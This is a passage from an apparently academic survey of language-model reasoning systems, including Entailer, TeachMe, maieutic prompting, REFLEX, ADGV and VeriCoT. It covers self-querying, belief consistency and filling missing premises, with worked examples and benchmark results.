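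In the best-performing version, the model writes six alternative premise sets for the hypothesis. The controller discards any set in which a premise or the inference step scores below 0.5, and keeps the best remaining set. It then treats each premise in that set as a new hypothesis and repeats the process, to a depth of three levels in the experiments.

### The score of a proof

The controller multiplies the scores of the premises by the entailment score to get a proof score $s_r$, and each statement keeps the larger of its direct and proof scores:

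$$s_r(H) = \Big(\prod_i s(p_i)\Big)\, s_e(P \vdash H), \qquad s(H) = \max\big(s_d(H),\, s_r(H)\big).$$

One of Tafjord and colleagues' hypotheses is that a suit of armor conducts electricity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives it a direct score of 0.60. The model then writes the premises "A suit of armor is made of metal" (0.95) and "Metals conduct electricity" (0.90), and gives the step an entailment score of 0.95. The proof score is

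$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.81.$$

This is higher than 0.60, so the controller keeps the proof. It then looks for support for "Metals conduct electricity". Suppose the model writes that metals contain free electrons (0.93) and that materials with free electrons conduct electricity (0.92), with an entailment score of 0.98. The product is about 0.84, which is lower than the premise's direct score of 0.90, so the controller drops this expansion. If the expansion had scored 0.96, the increase would have passed up the tree and raised the original hypothesis's score to about 0.87.

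A proof can never score higher than its entailment score, because no premise scores more than 1. The controller therefore doesn't expand a premise if the proposed step's entailment score is lower than the premise's direct score. The original hypothesis is always expanded and always takes its proof score, even if its direct score is higher, so that every answer comes with a proof.

A proof helps most when it replaces an uncertain statement with ones the model scores higher, as in the suit of armor example. It adds little to a statement such as "Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System", which the model already scores highly.

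### Where the search stops

LAMBADA needs a fact in the input to complete a branch of its proof, but Entailer is given no list of facts. Entailer ends a branch when more premises would no longer raise the score, and a missing fact seldom stops its search because the model can usually write it.

The rule only compares a premise's direct score with the score of the best argument the model can find for it. A premise with a direct score of 0.55 will therefore end a branch if the model can't find a higher-scoring argument. Tafjord and colleagues describe this as stopping at "strongly believed" facts, but some proofs may rest on statements that the model barely scores as true.

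The search is slow because the model writes and scores many candidates. A four-option question took about 80 seconds with one-level proofs and 360 seconds with proofs of up to three levels.

### Training and accuracy

Tafjord and colleagues trained the model on EntailmentBank, splitting the trees for its 1,313 training questions into 4,175 single steps. All of these steps are good and have true premises, so a model can't learn from them to recognise bad ones. To get bad examples, the team ran an early version of Entailer, with no checks, on the wrong answers to the same questions. Its output included the proof that a rabbit has six legs. Crowdworkers then judged the premises and the steps separately, which added 7,013 labelled premises and 3,391 labelled steps.

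The team tested the finished model, with no further training, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. OBQA has 500 test questions about elementary science, and the part of QuaRTz they used has 557 questions about how one quantity affects another. Choosing the answer with the best proof gave 75.2% on OBQA and 75.4% on QuaRTz, not significantly different from the 75.2% and 74.1% obtained by choosing the answer with the highest direct score. Allowing three levels of proof instead of one also made no significant difference, although about two-thirds of the OBQA proofs then used more than one level. Much larger models did far better on OBQA in the same year, with PaLM reaching 91.0% when its prompt included worked reasoning.

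Six annotators from the team's own institute compared one-level Entailer proofs with Macaw's explanations for the same 100 correct OBQA answers, without knowing that the explanations came from two systems. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's version 57% of the time and Macaw's 23%. They rated about 90% of Entailer's premises as correct and found nearly all the others too vague to judge.

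These ratings cover only correct answers, where false premises are likely to be rarer. Macaw writes free-form explanations without checking them, so it was bound to do worse on whether the conclusion follows. In more than a quarter of Entailer's proofs for correct answers, the annotators did not say that the conclusion clearly followed, although every step had passed the model's own check.

### What "faithful" and "truthful" mean here

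Tafjord and colleagues call Entailer's proofs "faithful" because the answer follows from the proof, and "truthful" because the proof reflects the model's own beliefs. The proofs are faithful in the sense that the controller always picks the option with the best proof. The team also tried picking the answer with the highest confidence, whether that confidence came from a proof or from the model directly. This no longer guaranteed faithfulness, because the chosen answer did not have the best proof in 16.8% of OBQA questions and 14.2% of QuaRTz questions.

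Even with the guarantee, the proof does not explain why the network scored a premise at 0.95. In *Language Models with Rationality*, which describes a later system built on Entailer, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) claim only that the explanation shows how the whole system reached its answer. They explicitly make no claim about the model's internal reasoning.

A faithful proof can also be a bad argument. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 OBQA questions that Entailer got wrong and direct answering got right. They attributed 47% of these errors to bad reasoning, 33% to a false belief, and 20% to the question itself. The most common reasoning fault was a premise that restated the conclusion. Another was arguing backwards, as in the proof that cooking requires a fire because cooking requires heat and fire can heat things. Some proofs ignored exceptions, such as one that concluded that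 seeds are often found inside strawberries because seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit.

"Truthful" is the more misleading word, because a proof can be truthful in this sense and still have a false premise. One proof's conclusion was that plants in a desert grow closer together, and its premises were that deserts have little water and that plants grow closer together as water decreases. The conclusion follows from the premises, and the model accepted both, but the second is false. Self-querying can't remove a falsehood that the model accepts, so it removes the six-legged rabbit only if the model scores "Animals have six legs" as false.

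It can also be unclear what a model believes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) measured how much language models' stated probabilities vary. Across repeats of the same prompt, the standard deviation averaged about 0.10, and describing the scoring rule in the prompt shifted the probabilities by about 0.12 on average. Entailer reads its scores from the model's output probabilities, so repeating a question should not change them, but rewording it might. A shift of 0.12 would be enough to reverse the choice between 0.84 and 0.90 in the armor example.

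Content effects may also influence the entailment score. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* found that models judged syllogisms best when the content agreed with what they had learned, less well when random strings replaced the nouns, and worst when the content contradicted what they had learned. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy but left this order unchanged. If Entailer's model has the same bias, a false premise that it accepts could raise both the premise's own score and the step's score, which are both factors in the product.

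*BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) introduces a dataset for measuring the two abilities separately. It has 3,000 steps, of which 1,787 are valid. Together, the 3,000 steps use 6,681 true statements and 2,319 false ones.

| Model | Judging statements | Judging steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Curie) | 74.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | 80.6% | 78.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 | 87.1% | 79.2% |

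Calling every statement true would score 74.2%, so the first model's 74.1% doesn't show that it could tell true statements from false ones. GPT-3.5 judged statements better than the larger GPT-3 model but judged steps worse, so a model can improve at one without improving at the other. Newer models would probably score higher, but a controller that relies on self-querying needs a model that can judge both statements and steps.

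### Correcting a stated belief

A user can see and correct a false belief in a proof. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) tested this with TeachMe, which adds a memory of users' corrections to Entailer.

In one exchange, the system answers that a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that pennies are made of copper. The system uses this correction but gives the same answer, now on the premise that magnets attract copper. When the user marks that premise as false, the system answers that a magnet cannot attract a penny. It stores both corrections and later uses one of them to answer a question about a copper pan.

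The model never changes. For each new question, a search program finds up to five stored facts that share words with the question and adds them to the prompt. For each fact, the controller also forces the model to write one proof that starts with it. These proofs must still pass self-querying, so the system can reject a user's correction if the model scores it as false. The model therefore has to judge statements it might never have written otherwise. *RankAlign* (2025) argues that research on the gap between what models write and what they endorse should also cover such statements.

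Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first simulated the user with a program that stored the key fact from the dataset's explanation whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OBQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz. This is a favourable test because many test questions depend on the same key facts as the training questions. The team redivided QuaRTz to create that overlap.

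On OBQA, 74 of the 500 answers changed from wrong to right, but the number of correct answers rose by only 22, so about 52 must have changed from right to wrong. In a sample of 50 of the improved answers, about a quarter relied on an irrelevant fact and an incoherent proof. When the stored facts didn't help, it was usually because the search had missed the relevant one.

Eight of the team's colleagues then taught the system using five questions it had got wrong. Accuracy on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. The team had chosen these questions because the system struggled with them, so scores had more room to rise than to fall. Of the users' actions, 61% supplied a new or missing fact and 12% marked a premise as false, so the experiment is better evidence that users can fill gaps in the model's recall than that they can correct its false premises.

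A correction can also cause errors on other questions. One user told the system that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns, which helped with a question about birds. When later asked which animal uses gills, the system retrieved the same fact and changed its answer from salmon to penguins.

Newer studies of feedback have mixed results. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that models fixed problems in their answers 9 to 35 percentage points more often with outside feedback than without it. On artificially corrupted answers, a small model's success rate rose from 42.7% to 77.9% and a large one's from 86.3% to 95.6%. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models received repeated feedback from another model that had the right answers, but their accuracy still levelled off below what they should have reached. Most of the remaining errors came from resistance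 to the feedback, not from faults in it, and the study ruled out overconfidence as the cause. Both studies gave feedback on whole answers, and correcting a single premise may be easier.

Another approach makes the effect of a correction depend less on how the model responds to it. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use the model to construct arguments about a claim, then derive the verdict from those arguments with a formal procedure. A user who disputes the verdict can contest the arguments behind it.

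### Explaining both answers

A controller can also look for errors without a user, by checking whether the model's statements contradict each other. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that gives the answers that a material is iron and that it is not metal, at least one of which must be wrong.

*Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) introduced an early system of this kind, BeliefBank. It stores a model's yes-or-no answers with a confidence for each, along with rules that connect them, such as that nothing is both a bird and a fish. People had to supply these rules. Breaking a rule carries a penalty. A program relabels answers to reduce the total penalty, and the system then asks the model some questions again with stored answers in the prompt.

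Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, use the model to generate the related statements. They found that GPT-3 answered "True" both to "One is a number that comes before zero" and to "One is a number that comes after zero", so a single answer was not a reliable sign of what it knew. Their method, named after Socrates' way of questioning people, has four stages:

1. The controller prompts the model to explain why the original statement $Q$ is true and why it is false, with up to three explanations for each.
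2. It checks each explanation $E$ by asking the model about both $E$ and its negation. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, the explanation passes. If not, the model has to explain why $E$ itself would be true and why it would be false. Branches that still contain no passing statement at the depth limit are removed.
3. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, identifies the logical relations between the statements.
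4. A MAX-SAT solver, a program that finds the true-or-false labels that satisfy the greatest total weight of constraints, labels all the statements, including $Q$.

The weight of an explanation depends on how differently the model treats it and its negation:

$$w_E = \frac{p(\text{True} \mid E) - p(\text{True} \mid \neg E)}{p(\text{True} \mid E) + p(\text{True} \mid \neg E)}.$$

One of Jung and colleagues' examples is the statement that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*. The model generates the explanation that this is false because Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*. If the model gives that explanation a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1, the explanation's weight is 0.8, but the weight would be zero if both had a probability of 0.9. Suppose another explanation, that Kirk commands a ship in *Star Wars*, has a weight of 0.3. The two explanations support opposite answers, so the solver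 rejects the second, which has the lower weight, and labels the original statement false.

Jung and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3 on three sets of true-or-false questions about common sense and general facts. The rival methods included self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over 20 chains of thought, and generated knowledge, which has the model write down relevant facts before it answers.

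| Method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.1% | 54.1% | 60.3% |
| Self-consistency | 61.4% | 60.8% | 70.5% |
| Generated knowledge | – | 59.7% | 75.4% |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5% | 69.5% | 85.2% |
| T5 (11 billion parameters), fine-tuned for the task | – | 68.5% | 89.5% |

Most of the gain on Com2Sense depended on explaining the explanations. Accuracy was 61.3% with one level of explanations, 72.5% with two and 72.4% with three. It fell to 65.6% when GPT-3's own probabilities replaced the smaller model's judgements about how statements relate, so those judgements also contributed substantially.

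The check in the second stage depends on how well the model handles negation. One way to negate a statement is to put "It is wrong to say that" in front of it, which produces a double negative if the statement already contains "not". *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was consistent across rewordings of the same problem only 50% of the time on problems with nested negation, compared with 86% for propositional logic. So a statement may fail the check because the model misreads its negation, even if the model has the fact right.

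### REFLEX

Maieutic prompting treats each explanation as enough by itself to support or refute a statement. It therefore can't represent the paperclip argument, which needs both the hospital's rule and the fact that paperclips are steel. Kassner and colleagues also point out that it never checks whether the model accepts the links between its explanations and the statements they support. Their system, REFLEX, handles both problems by using Entailer to write and score sets of premises that together support a statement.

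For each question, REFLEX builds a belief graph that covers all the answer options. It adds the negation of every statement, along with constraints that exactly one of each statement and its negation should be true and that exactly one answer option should be right. A typical graph has over 350 nodes. Changing the model's judgment of a statement adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in that judgment, and breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to the confidence in the rule. A MaxSAT solver then finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty.

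In one example, the model rejects "Heating ice will leave a puddle", although it accepts that heating ice makes it melt, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that the conclusion follows from these. If it rejects the conclusion with a confidence of 0.6 and accepts each premise and the rule with at least 0.9, then accepting the conclusion resolves the conflict by overriding the least confident judgment, and this gives the right answer. In REFLEX, a conclusion that the model firmly rejects can also count against the premises or the rule that led to it, whereas in Entailer support passes only from premises to conclusions.

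Kassner and colleagues define consistency as the share of rules with accepted premises whose conclusions are accepted too. They compared REFLEX with the same model answering directly:

| Dataset | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
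| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The rise in consistency is unsurprising because the solver is designed to remove violations of these rules. Accuracy is a more independent test, and it barely changed. Making a model's beliefs consistent helps when most of the relevant beliefs are true, but it can also spread a false one. In one case, the model correctly rejected the statement that river deltas are reservoirs that could always provide freshwater. But it had high confidence that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs could always provide freshwater, so the solver changed the correct verdict to match.

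Kassner and colleagues read 50 of the questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30%, the system had failed to generate an important rule. For example, it concluded that a human cannot survive the loss of a lung because the graph did not include the fact that people have two. The solver can find contradictions only among the statements in the graph, so it cannot catch an error if the model never generates the fact that would reveal it. In about another 30%, the solver failed to correct false beliefs.

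### Later uses of consistency

Several newer systems check consistency at other points. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates the steps of a chain of thought into logic. When a step needs unstated premises, the model proposes candidates, and the program keeps only those that don't contradict what it has already established. This test would accept the false premise "Animals have six legs" unless an earlier statement contradicted it. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) checks consistency across a series of questions about the same case. After each answer, a solver tests whether all the model's statements so far could be true together. If they couldn't, the solver identifies a conflicting set to guide a repair.

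*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses a method that resembles maieutic prompting. The model explains a claim first assuming it is true and then assuming it is false, and a second model compares the explanations. Given the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a well-informed model should name Canberra as the capital under either assumption.

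Training can also make a model more consistent, so that it needs no solver when it answers. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models for consistency on BeliefBank's facts and rules. These models were more consistent and more accurate than a method that corrects answers with an external solver. They also beat ordinary fine-tuning when only 5–10% of the facts were used for training.

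*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) labels whole datasets with Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, trained with this method and without human labels, performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision. This result is much stronger than REFLEX's unchanged accuracy, but training a model on consistent labels is a different task from repairing its answers to a single question.

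*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that such methods succeed when the model's starting beliefs are already a good approximation to the process that produced the data. Otherwise, the most coherent set of labels may follow something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain a feature that is more prominent to the model than truth and that people can't detect. Earlier research had shown that a related method could sort statements by such a feature instead of by truth.

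## Filling gaps in a given set of premises

Many practical problems fall between LAMBADA, which needs every premise in its input, and Entailer, which needs none. In these problems, people have written down most of the relevant premises but left out the ones they thought obvious. The hospital's rulebook contains the rule about steel objects, which a model should not have to guess. It lacks only the fact that paperclips are steel, which almost everyone knows. A system for such problems works from the given premises and has the model supply only the missing ones.

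### Abduction

To find a missing premise, the system starts with the conclusion and some of the premises, and infers another premise that would make the conclusion follow. This is called abduction, whereas deduction works out what follows from given premises. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) gave abduction its logical form. Someone observes a surprising fact C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is some reason to suspect A. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) traces this form through later philosophy.

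*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how this pattern comes from rearranging a valid argument. From "All A are B" and "C is A", it follows that C is B. Abduction swaps the last two statements, inferring "C is A" from "All A are B" and "C is B". This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, one might infer that paperclips are steel because all steel objects must stay out of the scanner room and so must paperclips. The same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that bank cards are steel, since hospitals keep those out too.

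In Peirce's pattern, someone has observed C, which lends A a little support. But a controller filling a gap usually doesn't know whether the conclusion is true, because that is the question it has to answer. If it accepts "Paperclips are made of steel" because this would prove that paperclips must stay out, and then uses it to prove that they must, it has argued in a circle. The new premise needs independent support.

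### A premise for every conclusion

One can always complete an argument by adding a premise. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) studies enthymemes, which are arguments with unstated premises or claims. In one of its examples, $r$ stands for "the weather report predicts rain" and $u$ for "you should take an umbrella". The claim $u$ does not follow from $r$ alone, but it does after adding $r \to u$, "if the report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella". One could also add "if the report predicts rain, you should sell your car", and it would then follow from $r$ that you should sell your car.

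The trick works for any argument. Let $G$ be all the given premises joined together and $Q$ the conclusion. Then

$$G \land (G \to Q) \;\equiv\; G \land Q.$$

Adding $G \to Q$ therefore always proves $Q$, and the addition is consistent with $G$ unless $G$ already implies $\neg Q$. When there is a gap, $G$ implies neither $Q$ nor $\neg Q$, so $G \to Q$ and $G \to \neg Q$ are both consistent with $G$. Adding the first proves $Q$ and adding the second proves $\neg Q$, and logic alone gives no basis for choosing between them.

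Some abduction tasks explicitly accept either a proof or a disproof. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), for example, instructs the model to supply one extra fact that would let the system prove a statement true or prove it false.

An older way to fill gaps is to assign numerical costs to assumptions. Stickel (1991), in *A Prolog-Like Inference System For Computing Minimum-Cost Abductive Explanations In Natural-Language Interpretation*, used abduction to work out what a listener should learn from a sentence, by finding the assumptions that would make its logical form provable. The costs let the system prefer one set of assumptions to another, but a low-cost assumption can still be false.

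### ProofWriter's missing facts

ProofWriter includes an abduction task that removes most of this freedom. The model receives a theory $C$ and a statement $Q$ that the theory can't prove. It has to name a fact $f_m$, other than $Q$, such that $C \cup \{f_m\}$ implies $Q$. It may not invent a rule, which excludes the umbrella trick. In an example published with the data (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), the statement is "The dog chases the dog", and the theory has a rule that anything big chases the dog. The missing fact is that the dog is big.

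The theories are so small that a program could try every possible fact and use a theorem prover to find which ones would complete a proof of the statement. The model had to list all of them, or output "None" if no single fact would do. After training on such problems, T5 gave exactly the right list for 93.5% of the statements from the deepest theories. Its F1, which combines the share of listed facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that are listed, was 97.3%. It found 98.7% of the facts that complete a one-step proof and 78.1% of those that complete a five-step one. Without further training, its answers were perfect on handwritten theories about birds, but its F1 fell to 64% on one about electrical circuits.

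General-purpose models do much worse on this task. Salimi and colleagues tested eleven of them on ProofWriter abduction, and the best, GPT-5.4, got an accuracy of 21.5% and an F1 of 61.6%. The same model was almost perfect on AbductionRules, a similar dataset in which the answer is short and tightly constrained. The researchers suggest that ProofWriter is harder partly because several facts may complete the same proof, which makes exact scoring harsh. The 21.5% may therefore understate how often the model finds a fact that works.

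Because the theories are fictional, neither result shows whether a model proposes true premises.

Tafjord and colleagues also saw a real-world use for abduction. If a model is given only the rule about mammals and answers that a whale has a belly button, a second model could abduce the missing fact, "A whale is a mammal", and write out the full proof. The reader could check this proof, but it would not show how the first model reached its answer.

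### Searching from both ends for what is missing

In *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information*, Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2022) built ADGV, a system that looks for missing premises in everyday English. They took entailment trees, removed one premise from each, and gave the system the remaining premises and the conclusion. ADGV then had to find the removed premise and build a proof that used it.

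It uses two fine-tuned T5 models with 3 billion parameters each. The forward model takes two premises and writes a conclusion. The backward model takes a conclusion and one premise, and writes the other premise needed to reach that conclusion. Sprague and colleagues trained both models on examples from EntailmentBank. For the backward model, they hid each premise of a step in turn and trained the model to restore it.

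The controller keeps one queue of pairs to try forward and another of pairs to try backward. In each round it takes the most promising pair from each queue and samples up to 10 conclusions and 40 candidate premises. Everything that passes the checks goes back into the queues, so a conclusion from the forward search can help the backward search, and a proposed premise can become the target of another backward step.

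The main check is a round trip. If the backward model has proposed $x'$ from the premise $x$ and the conclusion $c$, the controller gives $x$ and $x'$ to the forward model, without $c$, and gets a conclusion $c'$:

$$(x, c) \to x', \qquad (x, x') \to c'.$$

The controller keeps $x'$ only if $c'$ is close enough to $c$. In the hospital example, the backward model might generate "Paperclips are made of steel" or "Paperclips are small". Combined with the rule about steel, the first should lead the forward model back to "Paperclips must stay out of the scanner room", but the second should lead to a different conclusion, so the controller would drop it. Forward steps have to pass a corresponding test, in which the backward model recovers each premise from the conclusion and the other premise.

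Sprague and colleagues point out that the task has a trivial solution, which is to assume the conclusion. They found no principled way to forbid this, because nobody has a good definition of a basic premise. EntailmentBank's premises, for example, range from "revolving around means orbiting" to a full description of photosynthesis. The researchers therefore measured how often the search found the premise they had removed.

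### How often the premise came back

They tested the system on EntailmentBank and on a new set, Everyday Norms: Why Not?, which has 100 trees about whether an action is acceptable. One argument in this style is that taking a neighbour's property without asking is stealing, and stealing is wrong. No model had trained on this material. The table gives the share of removed premises each method recovered across 100 examples per dataset, with trees of all depths.

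| Method | EntailmentBank | Everyday Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Forward steps only | 0% | 0% |
| Backward steps only | 37% | 12% |
| Both, without round-trip checks | 39% | 13% |
| Both, with round-trip checks (ADGV) | 14% | 2% |
| One call that writes the premise, with no proof | 56% | 21% |

Forward steps recovered none of the removed premises, which confirms that those premises did not follow from the rest. The round-trip checks eliminated almost two-thirds of the system's successes on EntailmentBank and nearly all of them on Everyday Norms. With trees only one step deep, ADGV still recovered 53% of the removed premises on EntailmentBank and 30% on Everyday Norms. The lower results on Everyday Norms are not due only to the new subject, since its trees are also slightly larger and have fewer trivial steps that a model can skip.

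The checks left a much higher share of valid steps. People judged samples of 50 steps, and counted a backward step as valid if the new premise was true and the conclusion followed from it. Of all the steps the search explored, 40.4% were valid without the checks and 72.5% with them. In the top-ranked proofs, the figures were 52.8% and 87.0%. The recovery rates also somewhat overstate how well the unchecked version did, because they come from an automatic comparison. Annotators who read a sample of the supposed recoveries confirmed 68% for the unchecked version and 82% for ADGV.

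The single-call model recovered the most premises, but apparently did so partly by learning which keywords tend to be absent from such examples. Sprague and colleagues trained a version that never received the conclusion. It should have been unable to tell which premise was missing, but it still recovered 32% on EntailmentBank. A model can therefore produce the expected premise without working out what the argument requires.

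Low recovery also doesn't always mean the search failed, because the measure doesn't count other true premises that would complete the argument equally well.

The round trip can still pass a bad premise. In one case, the given premise was that reptiles do not have fur, and the conclusion was that animals in the taxonomic groups bird and reptile do not have fur. The system proposed "Birds do not have fur". This passed, although neither premise mentions taxonomic groups, so together they do not yield the conclusion. In another case, the system was trying to support the false statement "Grass and a cow are both a kind of plant" from the premise "A plant is a kind of living thing". It proposed "Grass and a cow are both living things". Sprague and colleagues use this case to show that the system cannot detect that a statement it is trying to support is false. The inference is also invalid, because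 a living thing is not necessarily a plant.

### Checking a finished chain of thought

The same problem arises after a model has written out its reasoning, because a chain of thought usually leaves some premises unstated. The controller in *VeriCoT* goes through the finished chain and does the following for each step:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula $F_i$. If this fails after several attempts, the controller marks the step "untranslatable".
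2. A solver tests whether the statements accepted so far contradict $F_i$. If they do, the step is a "contradiction".
3. If the accepted statements already entail $F_i$, the controller accepts the step.
4. Otherwise, the model proposes premises from the question, a supplied document or common knowledge. The controller discards any that contradict the accepted statements and joins the rest into $P_i$. If $F_i$ now follows, it accepts both. If not, the step is "ungrounded".

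A chain passes only if every step does. Suppose the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The document says that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify. The chain's opening step repeats the facts about Charlie, and the controller finds them in the question. The next step is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Nothing so far connects age with year of birth, so the model proposes a premise from common knowledge,

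$$\forall x, y \;\; \text{age}(x, y) \le y - \text{birthYear}(x),$$

which gives $2023 - 2005 = 18$. The chain then states that children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify, and this follows from the document's more generous limit of 21. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies needs nothing further. At the end, the reader has a list of the premises that the argument depends on, each labelled with where it came from.

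The tests used chains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote for ProofWriter, biomedical questions with research abstracts (BioASQ), and tax law questions (SARA). The third row of the table is calculated from the published totals.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers among chains that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
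| Right answers among chains that failed | 61% | 80% | 79% |

Searching for missing premises greatly increased the pass rate. Without it, no more than 3.3% of chains passed on any dataset, and with two other solver-based methods at most 14.8% passed. On ProofWriter, 94% of answers were right when the chain passed, compared with 61% when it failed. On the biomedical questions, the figures were 84% and 80%, so the check is little help in finding wrong answers there. A failed check on those questions more often means that the system could not translate or support a step than that the answer is wrong.

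### Why consistency does not establish truth

Step 4 keeps a premise unless it contradicts something already accepted. According to *VeriCoT*, if the chain had wrongly put Charlie's age at 15 or less, the check would report a contradiction with the premise about birth years. But that premise only says that he is at most 18, which is consistent with his being at most 15, so the solver would find no contradiction. The controller would then look for support, and the premise "Charlie is at most 15 in 2023" would pass the consistency test and prove the step. To reject it, the system would need the other half of the rule, that a person's age is at least one less than the difference between the current year and the birth year.

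A consistency check can therefore catch a false premise only if it conflicts with the available statements, and a gap is by definition a place where those statements are missing. For this reason, the system has an optional further check in which a language model judges whether each premise attributed to the document is really there, and whether each premise from common knowledge is acceptable. The example given is "the sky is purple", a premise that only this check would catch.

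The judge accepted 84% to 93% of the common-knowledge premises, depending on the dataset, and found 77% to 81% of them necessary. The judge is also a language model, so it may be wrong about the same facts as the model that proposed the premise. *VeriCoT* acknowledges in its limitations section that the method can't guarantee correct premises or a correct translation into logic.

The system can also return its objections to the model and ask for a better chain. On ProofWriter, this raised the share of chains that passed from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of right answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, the pass rate rose by 8 to 10 points and accuracy by about one point. A higher pass rate doesn't show whether the model corrected its reasoning or just wrote chains that pass the check more easily. The check was more useful for choosing training data. A small Qwen model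 trained on chains that had passed both the solver and the judge answered 51.1% of ProofWriter problems correctly, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen chains.

### Helpful and unhelpful premises

Feng and Hunter tested a solver on both "helpful" and "unhelpful" premises. To generate the helpful ones, they gave DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim, and asked for one, two or three short statements leading from the premise to the claim. In the same prompt, they asked for unhelpful ones, leading to something that contradicted the claim or was irrelevant to it.

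The arguments came from two existing datasets, which include a helpful and an unhelpful premise for each item. ARCT contains arguments about public issues. The other dataset, which the paper calls ANLI, contains short stories with a gap in the middle. In one story, Jane teaches piano and spends the morning sipping coffee and reading a book. The helpful premise is that none of her students had a lesson that day, and the unhelpful one is that two of them arrived early.

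A parser turns the sentences into formulas. The system treats two phrases as the same if their word embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) are similar enough, because exact matching would almost always fail. For example, "tiger walk" can match "tiger move". A solver then tests whether the premises entail the claim. The table shows how often the solver found an entailment in 250 arguments per setting, all of which had helpful premises.

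| Premises added | ANLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated statement | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The generated premises did better than the datasets' own, and longer chains did better than short ones. These results may be less impressive than they look, because DeepSeek was given the claim and could use similar words, and every further statement gives the solver more phrases to match. On ANLI, the solver also found an entailment in half of the arguments without any added premises, although Jane's job doesn't entail that she spent the morning reading.

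A solver that always answered "entailed" would score 100% in this table, so the unhelpful premises are the more demanding test. With equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful premises, that solver would get an F1 of 0.67 for recognising entailment. The best F1 with three generated statements was 0.67 on ANLI and 0.58 on ARCT. For recognising non-entailment it was 0.75 and 0.72, so the system did tell the two kinds apart, but only weakly. Feng and Hunter note that they classified fixed premises and did not test a model that is free to add any premise.

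A yes-or-no test has another drawback, which is that two rival premises often get the same verdict. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, replace it with a score that they call logical resistance:

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta T}{C_{\max}} - R.$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the extra conflict that arises when the solver has to make the claim true, $C_{\max}$ scales it, and $R$ is the share of the claim that the premises already support. The system chooses the candidate with the lower score. It also averages over different ways of linking phrases in the premises to phrases in the claim, because the most likely link may be wrong. Compared with using only the most likely links, averaging raised accuracy on five tasks by 3 to 31 percentage points. Most of the larger gains came from breaking ties. When a tie earned half a mark, the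 gains were 0.5 to 6 points.

The score compares two candidates and does not measure whether either is valid. If both are bad, one of them still wins.

### Noticing that something is missing

A system has to notice a gap before it can fill it. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, tested this on SNOMED CT, a medical terminology with more than 350,000 axioms, most of which are statements that one category belongs to another. OWL is the standard language for writing such sets of axioms. For each conclusion, they found a justification, which is a minimal set of axioms that entails it. They then removed between one and four axioms, translated the rest into English, and asked OpenAI's o4-mini whether the conclusion still followed.

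Its F1 was about 0.93 however many axioms were missing, compared with 0.67 for always answering that the premises were sufficient. This is encouraging because the axioms are real medical facts. The model may already have learned some of the missing ones, but it still mostly detected that the input lacked them.

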